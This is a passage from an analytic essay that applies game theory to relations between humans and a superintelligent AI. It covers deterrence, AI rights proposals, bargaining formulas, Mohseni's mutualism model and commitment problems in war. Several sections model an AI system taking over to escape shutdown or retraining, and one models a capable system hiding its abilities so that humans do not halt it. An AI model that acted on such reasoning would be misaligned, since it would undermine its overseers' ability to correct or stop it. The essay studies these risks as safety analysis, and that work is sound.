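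Retaliation also has to come reasonably soon. If she takes ten years to notice that he is cheating, he collects 15 ten times before his payoff drops to 1, and he prefers cooperating only if his discount factor is above about 0.90. An agent that could hide its defections indefinitely would never face retaliation.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The simplest entry, tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament. Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first. It never outscores its opponent in any match, but it did well overall because many other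 programs cooperated with it.

Any two of Axelrod's programs could lower each other's scores by the same amount, and neither could remove the other from the tournament.

The general result is the folk theorem. Each player in a repeated game has some payoff that the others cannot push him below, which in this prisoner's dilemma is 1, since he can always defect. Roughly, the theorem holds that if the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more than this on average can be an equilibrium. Cooperating every year is one such pattern. But defecting every year is also an equilibrium, and so are many patterns that favor one player.

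Suppose a superintelligence defects in four years out of five while humans cooperate every year. Its payoff averages 14 a year and theirs averages 2. If humans are patient enough, they will put up with this, because rebelling would leave them with 1 a year. Repetition can therefore keep a relationship going without making it good for the weaker side.

### Ending the relationship for good

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defection can retaliate the following year. A superintelligence might be able to destroy humans or disarm them so thoroughly that they could never retaliate. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gets 15 in the year it attacks and V in each later year, when it is on its own. Cooperating for 10 a year is then at least as good for it as attacking only if δ × (15 − V) is at least 5.

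If V is 1, the agent does as badly alone as it would under permanent retaliation, and the required discount factor is again about 0.36. If V is 9, the agent needs a discount factor of about 0.83, because it loses only 1 a year by getting rid of humans. If V is 10, the agent does as well without humans as with them, so the discount factor would have to be 1, and no amount of patience would make the agent prefer to cooperate.

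Above that point, patience makes an agent harder to deter, because a patient agent will accept a terrible war for a small permanent gain. Suppose V is 11 and ending the relationship also brings a one-off loss, such as the damage from a war. To deter the agent, that loss has to be at least 6 if the agent's discount factor is 0.5, at least 14 if it is 0.9, and at least 104 if it is 0.99.

A risk of defeat deters a patient agent much better, because the agent could lose its whole future. If V is 11, there is no other cost, and a failed attack would leave the agent with nothing, then about a 12 percent chance of failure is enough to deter it at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 9 percent is enough at 0.99. People who want a patient superintelligence to fear retaliation therefore need some real chance of stopping it, or a way to reduce what it could have for a very long time afterwards.

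### Giving AI systems something to lose

The most detailed attempt to use repeated dealings in this way comes from a law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones and can plan strategically, and they ask what each side would do under present law. They call this situation the "state of nature", because the law gives an AI system no protection. Each side can attack the other or ignore it, with these payoffs, the AI system's first:

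| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI system down, retraining it, or taking total control of it. For the AI system, it means doing anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack.

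Salib and Goldstein derive these payoffs from the incentives and legal backing of the companies that own AI systems. A system that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 percent, so the owner wants to replace it, and the police and courts will back the owner. The system can foresee this. The payoffs also assume that attacking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

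Threatening an AI system with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down and has nothing further to lose. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not help either, because if one side broke it, there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case.

Humans might promise not to delete the system while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this promise raises the system's payoff from 0 to 1,500 when it submits and humans exploit it, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience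 worthwhile for the system, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the system alone, but it would then attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI system could then agree to develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, this exchange would be a small prisoner's dilemma, like the swap of caps. An enforceable contract lets either party sue if the other breaks it, so both perform and each gains 3. The system needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue for injuries so that people cannot dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

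A single exchange worth 3 would not deter either side from seizing 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack would end the trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Courts can protect each small exchange but cannot enforce peace between the two sides. The prospect of many more exchanges gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

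The arithmetic works only if the agent discounts the future very little from one exchange to the next. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But at a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000 today, so no number of them would be enough. The discount factor has to be at least 0.9994. That is not very demanding if the parties trade once a day, since it means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80 percent of this year's, but if they trade once a year, the agent would have to be extraordinarily patient.

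The model also assumes that an attacker will never get more than the 5,000, though a system that had defeated humanity would presumably go on producing things. This is the problem of V again, and here it decides the result. If the system could earn 2 per round by itself, trade would need 5,000 rounds to overtake attack instead of 1,667, and if it could earn 3, trade would never catch up.

Another difficulty is that the model sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had already earned from trade. The article's appendix has a three-round version in which each side gets 12 by cooperating throughout and a lone attacker gets 10 in total. If the attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would have 18 after attacking in the third. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, reasoning backwards, in the first.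 The article does say that cooperation requires a relationship with no fixed end, and in such a relationship an attacker would at least give up future trade whenever it attacked.

Salib and Goldstein cite two studies as evidence that trade promotes peace. In one, Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In the other, an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither side could expect to do without the other easily. In their less encouraging example from Portugal, the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of Jewish merchants and drove out much of the country's commercial class, although this damaged Portuguese trade. The merchants were useful to the country, but the Inquisition could take their property and use it to pursue more victims.

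### How much power the argument allows

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, which they define as roughly human abilities, with a wide margin on either side. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. The strongest systems could reliably overpower humanity and, they write, "may simply not need anything from humans". If the first systems that people consider for rights are already that strong, granting them rights makes no difference: "We are dead either way." They concede that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible."

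They do not think every superintelligence would be at that limit. An agent can be far more intelligent than any human and still have something to lose. To ignore what it could lose in a war, it would have to be almost certain of winning so quickly, and with so few losses, that humans could not even destroy the resources it wanted. Because of comparative advantage, it might also gain by leaving some work to humans, even if it could do all of it better.

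Rights could make the outcome worse, though. A system of moderate power might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and attack once it no longer needed anyone. Humans might have had some chance against the original system but would have none against the stronger one. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. A system with property can lose it, so fines and bans on doing business would then have some effect, but only while humans could still impose them.

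Salib and Goldstein also suggest preparing retaliation that would work even after humans were defeated. Humans could build an automatic system that crippled the world's production of advanced AI chips if an AI takeover succeeded. Losing the chips might hurt an AI system badly and people only modestly. In the earlier illustration, if this reduced V from 11 to 9, an agent with a discount factor above 0.83 would again prefer cooperation. The threat would work only if the agent knew about it in advance and could not disable the mechanism, stockpile enough chips beforehand, or rebuild the factories quickly. A shortage that lasted only a few years would be a one-off loss, which a very patient agent might accept.

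### Confrontation or assurance

Two further models give opposite impressions of whether peace is possible. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes an AI system that earns the same reward in every period it runs. If it stays under human control, there is a fixed chance in each period that humans will shut it down permanently. It can instead take over, which always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown, but it then suffers a one-off loss and also forgoes one period's reward.

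Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 per period, has a discount factor of δ, has a chance p of being shut down each period while under control, and loses C by taking over. Staying under control is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)), and taking over is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. If δ is 0.99 and p is 1 percent, staying is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the system takes over if C is less than about 49 periods' reward. A system with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take over even if C were zero and it had a 50 percent chance of being shut down each period.

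Saklakov then lets humans respond. They can trust the system or strike first, and both sides know each other's incentives. If the system would gain by attacking people who trusted it, they will not trust it, so the only equilibrium is conflict. If it would lose by attacking them, trust and cooperation can also be an equilibrium. If it would neither gain nor lose, Saklakov counts the case as one without stable peace, but by the usual definition peace would still be an equilibrium because neither side could gain by abandoning it.

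In this model, more patience makes the system more likely to fight, which is the reverse of the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reason is that humans contribute nothing to the system's income, so it loses nothing by ending the relationship. Another is that the system risks shutdown every period it cooperates and escapes that risk by attacking, so shutdown doesn't serve as a punishment for bad behavior. In the example, if there were no chance of shutdown, cooperating would be worth 100 and taking over at most 99, so the system would leave humans alone.

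Small changes to the assumptions can therefore restore peace. If takeover had a cost of 1 and could fail, and failure meant shutdown, the system would need about a 52 percent chance of success to try it. If takeover were certain to succeed, human cooperation would have to nearly double the system's income to prevent an attack. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.1 percent, an increase of about 8 percent would be enough. Humans can deter the system better by reserving shutdown for real betrayals than by using it unpredictably, provided they can recognize a betrayal in time to act.

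The alternative is to treat the situation as an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) retells the standard story, in which a hunter can safely catch a hare alone or join another hunter in going after a stag. The stag is worth more, but catching it takes both hunters. Hunting the stag together and each catching a hare are both equilibria. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but each may doubt that the other will cooperate.

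Totschnig's *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025) considers an AI system that might try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. According to Mossakowski and Grass's *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), Totschnig models this as an assurance game in which each side may be able to eliminate the other, but both gain more from cooperation than from dominance. He concludes that humanity's best option is to surrender first, as long as the chance that the system has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

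Surrender would help if the system were attacking only out of fear. In Saklakov's example, surrender would reduce the chance of shutdown to zero and so remove the motive for a takeover. But suppose a takeover had a cost of 1 and would also give the system land or energy that humans were using. If this raised its income by a little over 2 percent, the system would still attack, and people who had surrendered could no longer retaliate.

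The confrontation game and the assurance game differ mainly in what the agent gains by attacking people who leave it in peace. If it gains more than it would by living with them, conflict is the only equilibrium. If it gains less, peace is possible but not guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein's game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in this way, once trade is worth more than the 5,000 payoff from a one-sided attack.

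Even then, each side has to trust the other a lot if trade is only slightly better. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, a player should cooperate only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other side will. At 6,000, it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 10,000 only about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, before they are dangerous, partly because humans would then be giving up control they could still keep, which would be a convincing sign of peaceful intentions.

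Mossakowski and Grass think Totschnig's model is too static, because each side moves only once and humans have no way to show they are willing to cooperate. They would rather aim for a Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, since each player's cooperation gives the other 10 instead of 0. This requires each side to know what the other wants, to believe the other is trying to provide it, and to be able to detect betrayal and ensure that it harms the betrayer's reputation. They write that current AI development "fails all three conditions".

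An indifferent agent would not aim for a Berge equilibrium even if all three conditions held, because it would have no reason to do what was best for humans unless it gained by it. Mossakowski and Grass recognize that people can no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses human abilities. They hope that humans can raise AI systems somewhat as parents raise children, giving them more independence as they develop their own moral norms. A superintelligence with such norms might well spare people, but it would no longer be indifferent to them.

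## Bargaining power and what a weaker party can secure

Even if patience and fear of retaliation prevent conflict, they don't determine how the two sides divide the gains, since almost any division that both prefer to conflict can last. Cooperative game theory studies that division, assuming the parties can make binding agreements. This is about as favorable a setting as a weaker party could hope for, but its share still depends on what the stronger party could achieve without it and how much harm the stronger party could do to it.

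### Two formulas for dividing a gain

A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that two parties could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for a rule for choosing one agreement from this information. He required that no other available agreement be better for both parties, and that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. The agreement must also stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if the units of either party's payoff change. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

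In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter nine small possessions but have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher one. If the numbers were sums of money and the two could also pay each other, the best swap would create a total gain of 18, and each would get 9.

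Suppose a superintelligence and humanity can together make 100 units of something that both want and can divide freely. Without a deal, the agent would make 90 and humans would make 5. A deal therefore adds 5, and Nash's rule splits that gain equally, so the agent gets 92.5 and humans get 7.5. The rule assumes equal bargaining skill. In a later version that allows unequal bargaining power, an agent with nine tenths of the power would take nine tenths of the gain, and humans would get 5.5.

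Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) gives a method that works for any number of players. In effect, it has the players join one at a time and credits each with the amount it adds to what the group can make. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. If humans join first, they add 5. If they join after the agent, they raise the total from 90 to 100, adding 10. Their average is 7.5, the same as under Nash's rule. The two methods always agree when there are two players who can divide their payoff freely.

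Shapley derived the value from four conditions. The players divide everything the whole group makes, interchangeable players get the same amount, and a player's value in two combined games is the sum of its values in each. The fourth condition, the null-player property, is that a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

### When the stronger party can take what the weaker one has

Nash limited his 1950 theory to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That would rule out taking the other's resources without payment. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. The disagreement point then includes what each would do to the other if they failed to agree.

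Suppose that the agent in the example could seize the resources humans live on. The total from working together is still 100, but the shares change:

| If there is no deal | Agent alone | Humans alone | Gain from a deal | Agent's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves humans' resources alone | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| The agent seizes humans' resources | 98 | 0 | 2 | 99 | 1 |
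| The agent seizes them and needs no human help | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the middle row, humans accept 1 because they would otherwise get nothing. They gain from the agreement, and nobody has to fight, but they had 5 before the agent came along. Neither formula includes this baseline, which is what humans would have had if the agent had never existed. In the last row, humans are null players, and both formulas give them nothing.

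Under these formulas, a party's share depends on its contribution, so they do not protect anyone who has nothing to contribute. But humans can be useless to the agent and still end up with more than 0. If the agent could make 95 by itself without touching their resources, and they could still make 5, a deal would add nothing and they would keep their 5 unless the agent could take it.

If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, humans get 50 minus half the amount by which the agent's no-deal payoff exceeds theirs. The agent can therefore gain by threatening an action that would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt humans more. Suppose that in the first row the agent could give up 2 of its 90 to destroy humans' 5. Without a deal, the agent would then have 88 and humans 0, so the agent's share under a deal would rise from 92.5 to 94. The threat has to be credible to work, and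 humans may doubt it because the agent would rather keep the 2 if talks failed.

By the same arithmetic, if the agent can seize humans' resources, they get back to 5 only if they can reduce what it would have without a deal from 98 to 90. To do that, they would need to be able to withhold something the agent needs or harm its interests.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long such leverage would last. Mutualism is a biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars have suggested that humans and AI will need each other, or that law or human control will keep the relationship good for people. Mohseni tests whether it could stay that way whatever the AI wanted.

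In the model, humans and the agent divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but each additional unit adds less. Before the agent existed, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The agent's technology raises s. If s is 4, humans need a quarter of the resources to match their baseline.

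The agent uses the remaining resources for its own goal, and its capability is the output it gets from each unit. It may depend on human labor, institutions and infrastructure, which need some minimum share to keep going, say 0.1. If humans get less than that, the agent's productivity falls to a fraction of its full level, called its independence. At 0 the agent can produce nothing without humans, and at 1 it is just as productive without them.

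Suppose first that the agent is indifferent to humans, has a capability of 10, and is 0.6 independent. Alone, it would produce 6. If it leaves humans the 0.25 share they need, it gets 7.5, so both sides can gain. It would accept any human share up to 0.4, where it would get 6, the same as working alone.

If the agent's independence is 0.8, it would produce 8 alone, so it won't give humans a share of 0.25, which would leave it with 7.5. It would still like to give them the minimum share of 0.1, which would leave it with 9. At that share, the humans' payoff is only about 0.33, roughly half of what they had before the agent existed.

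With these figures, exchange can keep both sides above their baselines only if the agent's independence is below 0.75. The agent's capability doesn't affect this limit. An agent a hundred times as capable would compare 800 with 750 instead of 8 with 7.5 and make the same choice. Higher human productivity does raise the limit, because humans then need a smaller share. If s were 40, they would need only 0.025, but the agent would still have to leave them 0.1 to keep them useful, so the limit would be 0.9.

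Below the limit, a deal that benefits both sides exists, but the parties may agree on one that does not. Suppose that the agent depends on humans completely but has all the bargaining power, and that humans would lose half their baseline payoff in a breakdown. The agent can then offer the minimum share of 0.1. Humans accept because this gives them 0.33, slightly more than the 0.32 they would get after a breakdown. If they would lose only a fifth, they would get about 0.51 without a deal. The agent would then have to offer them a share of nearly 0.18, which would still leave them below their baseline.

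Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62.3 percent of them, a deal could put both sides above their baselines without requiring any care for humans, but the parties reached such a deal in only 36.8 percent. Bargaining power accounts for the difference. Both figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities.

### The cost humans can impose

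So far, the agent has lost only human help in a breakdown. If humans could also damage it, they would have a second kind of leverage. Mohseni's central result is that an indifferent agent leaves humans above their baseline only while the sum of its dependence on them (1 minus its independence) and the damage they can do to it exceeds the share they need. Mohseni measures the damage as a fraction of what the agent could produce at full productivity with all the resources.

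An agent that is 0.8 independent has a dependence of 0.2, which is 0.05 short of the 0.25 that humans need. Humans could make up the shortfall by being able to destroy more than 5 percent of the agent's potential output. If the agent were fully independent, they would need to be able to destroy more than 25 percent.

The agent's capability does matter here. Suppose humans could destroy at most 3 units of output. That is 30 percent of the potential output of an agent with a capability of 10, which is enough even if the agent is fully independent. For an agent with a capability of 100, it is only 3 percent. To keep the share at 30 percent, the damage humans could do would have to grow as fast as the agent's potential output.

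Even with enough leverage of this kind, a good deal is possible but not guaranteed. A fully independent agent facing a 30 percent loss would accept any human share below 0.3, including many below 0.25. It would also be better off if humans did not exist, so Mohseni does not count the relationship as mutualism.

### How much the agent would have to care

The model also allows the agent to care about people. Its alignment, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the human payoff, and the remaining weight goes to its own output. An indifferent agent has an alignment of 0.

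Suppose the agent is fully independent and humans cannot make it worse off. If its capability is 10, leaving them 0.25 of the resources reduces its output by 2.5 and gives them a payoff of 0.63. This is worthwhile to the agent only if its alignment is above about 0.80. If its capability is 100, leaving them the same share reduces its output by 25, and its alignment must be above about 0.98. No method of bargaining can secure this share at lower alignment. If the agent has all the bargaining power, the thresholds rise to about 0.87 and 0.99, because it stops giving once it values keeping the next bit of resources more than giving it to them.

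The alignment numbers depend on the units. Multiplying human payoffs by ten to express them in smaller units would lower an agent's alignment from 0.80 to 0.28 without changing its behavior. The required alignment rises toward 1 as capability grows whatever the units, but only if the agent's goals are insatiable, meaning that it always has a valuable use for more resources. When Mohseni solved the model again with goals whose value did not grow with capability, no combination of parameters required an alignment of 0.9 or more.

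An AI system's care for humans might not last, either, because a system that gives resources away has fewer left to spread with. Suppose that systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and that aligned systems leave humans 25 percent of their resources while misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 40 percent of misaligned systems and confiscate half of what those systems hold, misaligned systems lose 20 percent on average, which is less than aligned systems give away, so the misaligned ones spread. If monitors catch 80 percent, the average loss is 40 percent and the misaligned ones die out. But if the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, this works only while fewer than 37.5 percent of the systems are misaligned, because above that share there are too few honest monitors.

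### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what follows if the agent no longer needs humans and humans can no longer hurt it much. It is an assumption that growing capability would create these conditions, increase the agent's bargaining power, and increase the damage that a breakdown would do to humans.

Each of these could be wrong. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case the agent's dependence on them might not end. Or the agent might get everything it wants without touching what humans have. Humans would then stay at their baseline if bargaining failed, as they did with their 5 in the earlier example. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that an agent could leave people worse off without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

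Biology offers some support for the idea that a weaker partner is protected only while it is useful. Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, have survived inside far larger hosts for a very long time. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do what the mitochondrion had done for it. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

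Laws could protect people who were no longer useful to the agent, but only if someone enforced them. By then, the agent would gain nothing from the trade that Salib and Goldstein want to encourage through legal rights. Mohseni argues that once humans had lost all leverage, only another AI system or a constraint built into the agent could enforce a law against it. People would then depend on whether that system cared about them or whether the constraint worked.

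### Competition on each side

In Mohseni's model, competition between superintelligences for human help raises the share humans receive, but only up to a point. If two agents that are each 0.6 independent bid for human help, and humans can work with only one of them, the bidding raises the human share to 0.4, where the winner does no better than the loser. If the agents are 0.9 independent, the bidding stops at 0.1, which is less than half of what humans need. More bidders would not change this, because none of them would offer more than human help is worth. Agents that were copies of one model might not bid against each other at all.

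People get less from the agent if they compete with each other to help it. Suppose that the agent can make 60 alone and 100 with human help, and that people would have nothing if they were left out. If all of humanity bargains as one, it gets 20, half of the 40 that its help adds. Now suppose there are two groups and the agent needs only one of them. If one group asks for 20, the other can offer the same help for 19, and they undercut each other until they are asking for close to 0. Mohseni shows that in such a case each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the agent needs the help. The Shapley value gives each group slightly more, about 6.7, but their combined 13.3 is still less than the 20 they would have got by bargaining as one.

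People who control something that the agent cannot get elsewhere are in a much better position. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 percent of the population controls the computing hardware on which the agent depends. This group stays above its baseline until the agent's independence exceeds 0.92, even if the agent does not care about the group at all. When the agent's independence is only 0.5, everyone else needs its alignment to be at least 0.81 to stay above their baseline. The results differ because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the small group's figures, they too would need no alignment at 0.5 independence. Keeping control of computing chips could therefore preserve human leverage over an agent while doing little for most humans.

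### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

If human leverage is likely to shrink, making a good agreement now may be difficult, because a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes this problem between opponents in war. War is costly, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and the growing side's inability to commit is one reason they may fail to reach it.

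Suppose humans and an agent share resources that yield 100 a year. A war would give the winner everything permanently but destroy a fifth of the yield. The agent has a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. Both sides know all this, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so without a war the resources are worth 1,000 today.

If humans fight now, they can expect 640 and the agent 160, and the war destroys the remaining 200. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave humans 65 a year and the agent 35, since this is worth 650 to humans and 350 to the agent. But from next year the agent could expect an average of 64 a year from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 35. The most it would then leave humans is 36 a year. Even if it let them have all 100 this year, the total would be worth only 424 to them today, so they do better to fight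 now and expect 640.

Neither side has misjudged the other, and the agent need not be planning an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders were more willing to risk a war because they worried about Russia's growing military strength. A Russian promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans would have been worth little, because a stronger Russia would have had a strong reason to break it.

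Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down if what one side can secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In the example, the agent could secure 160 by fighting this year or 640 by fighting next year, which is worth 576 today. The rise is 416, while peace saves only 200. If the agent's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, the rise would equal the saving, and a peaceful deal would be barely possible.

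The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the agent's chance of winning still rises from 20 to 80 percent, but by 10 points a year. Humans could then keep the whole yield for six years and take 36 a year after that, which is worth about 660 to them today. They would get only 640 by fighting, so peace is possible. The agent would also accept this arrangement, because at every stage it gains more by waiting than by attacking.

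An advantage to striking first can have the same effect, because waiting gives the other side that advantage. If whoever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning, and war still destroys a fifth of what is at stake, each side can expect 52 out of 100 by attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both sides that much.

### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who worked with Salib on AI rights, applies these ideas in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with human ones. He argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong in this case.

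Shifts in power are one obstacle to a bargain. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. Goldstein notes that some of the most important disputes would be about power itself. Humans might want an off-switch, and an AI system might want the right to improve its own abilities. Compromise is hard because even limited self-improvement would strengthen the system in the next round of bargaining. Fearon describes a similar dispute in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more.

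The two sides might also disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and war would destroy a fifth of it. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 from fighting, and no peaceful division can give both that much. Goldstein argues that such disagreements are likely because test scores are a poor guide to how an AI system would perform in a war, and no such war has taken place. He adds that many people may find it hard to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent.

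Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare cities or civilians because both have them. An AI system may have no equivalent, so humans would have little they could offer to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

Goldstein's main remedy for power shifts is to limit how fast AI abilities grow and prevent AI systems from improving themselves. This fits Powell's condition, since slower growth leaves more room for a peaceful deal. But Goldstein excludes systems dramatically stronger than humans from his analysis. The losses from war no longer matter to such systems, he writes, any more than they do "to humans who step on ant-hills". The commitment problem therefore matters mostly while a superintelligence is still gaining power and humans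 can still stop it.

### Whether early commitments would help

Mohseni's model includes a peaceful version of preventive war. Humans make one agreement with the agent and then decide whether to halt its development or let it become more capable and independent, after which the two sides bargain again. Humans halt it if they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first, even when a different second agreement would have been better for both sides. If the agent could commit in advance to a particular share, humans would never halt it in such cases.

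An agent's partial concern for humans can make wasteful halting more common. In Mohseni's worked example, an indifferent agent led humans to halt wastefully in 65 percent of the possible later situations. With an alignment of 0.8, the share rose to 86 percent, because the agent treated humans so well at first that they had more to lose by continuing. The share fell to 43 percent at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

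Humans would also have to know when to halt a system. If they would halt any system that looks too capable, a capable system has a reason to look weak. Suppose it values continuing at 100 and tests would expose the deception 60 percent of the time. It will then hide its abilities if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 40. Mohseni points out that an aligned system would have the same incentive, so this kind of deception would not show that a system was misaligned.

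A binding agreement would remove much of the difficulty, and humans would gain most from making it early. In the example of the shared 100, humans could insist on 64 to 84 a year if they negotiated this year, because the agent can expect only 16 a year from fighting. A year later the positions are reversed, and humans could hope for between 16 and 36 a year.

The agreement would be hard to enforce because the agent will later be much stronger and may be able to outthink any enforcer. Fearon mentions that a rising power can instead limit its own strength or transfer some of it to the other side. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to gain some too. An agent could similarly accept a cap on its computing power or leave essential hardware under human control. Humans would not have to trust its future intentions, but the arrangement would last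 only until the agent found a way around it.

Humans who accept a commitment instead of halting the agent therefore take the risk that it will fail. Suppose that if it fails, they get the promised amount this year and 36 a year after that. If the deal promises them 65 a year, they should accept it over fighting only if they are at least 96 percent sure that it will hold. If it promises them 80 a year, they need to be only 60 percent sure.

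## Trade and comparative advantage

In Mohseni's model, people lose their protection once the agent can do without them. A common reply is that no agent would reach that point, because trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything. A superintelligence might do every job better than humans, but it is unlikely to be better at all of them by exactly the same factor. Each side would then gain by specializing in the work for which it gives up least and trading for the rest. The agent would be better off with people than without them, so it would trade with them rather than destroy them.

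The English economist David Ricardo published the theorem on gains from trade in 1817, but it does not imply that a superintelligent agent would not destroy people.

### Why the better producer still gains

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates the theorem with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to do either. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and they can make everything themselves or let Freedonia swap 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs:

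| | Freedonia makes | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania makes | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without trade** | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 26 | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 50 |
| **With trade** | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 25 | 45 hotdogs, no buns | 45 |

Freedonia has an absolute advantage in both goods because it makes each of them faster. Both countries can still gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, it spends 8 hours baking the buns instead of 9 making the hotdogs itself. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the hotdogs instead of 20 baking the buns.

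Trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog would leave both countries better off. The same reasoning works for any two parties and any two goods, as long as the parties give up different amounts of one good to make the other. At a rate between those amounts, the seller receives more than it gave up, and the buyer gives less than it would have given up to make the good itself. If Freedonia needed only 4 hours to make 10 hotdogs, it too would give up 1.5 buns for each, and neither country could gain from trade.

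Both countries would still gain from trade if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods. Freedonia would still give up 2.25 buns per hotdog, and the same swap would still save Sylvania 5 hours. But Freedonia would save only a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds. If ordering and checking the hotdogs took longer than that, Freedonia would make its own.

### What the theorem assumes

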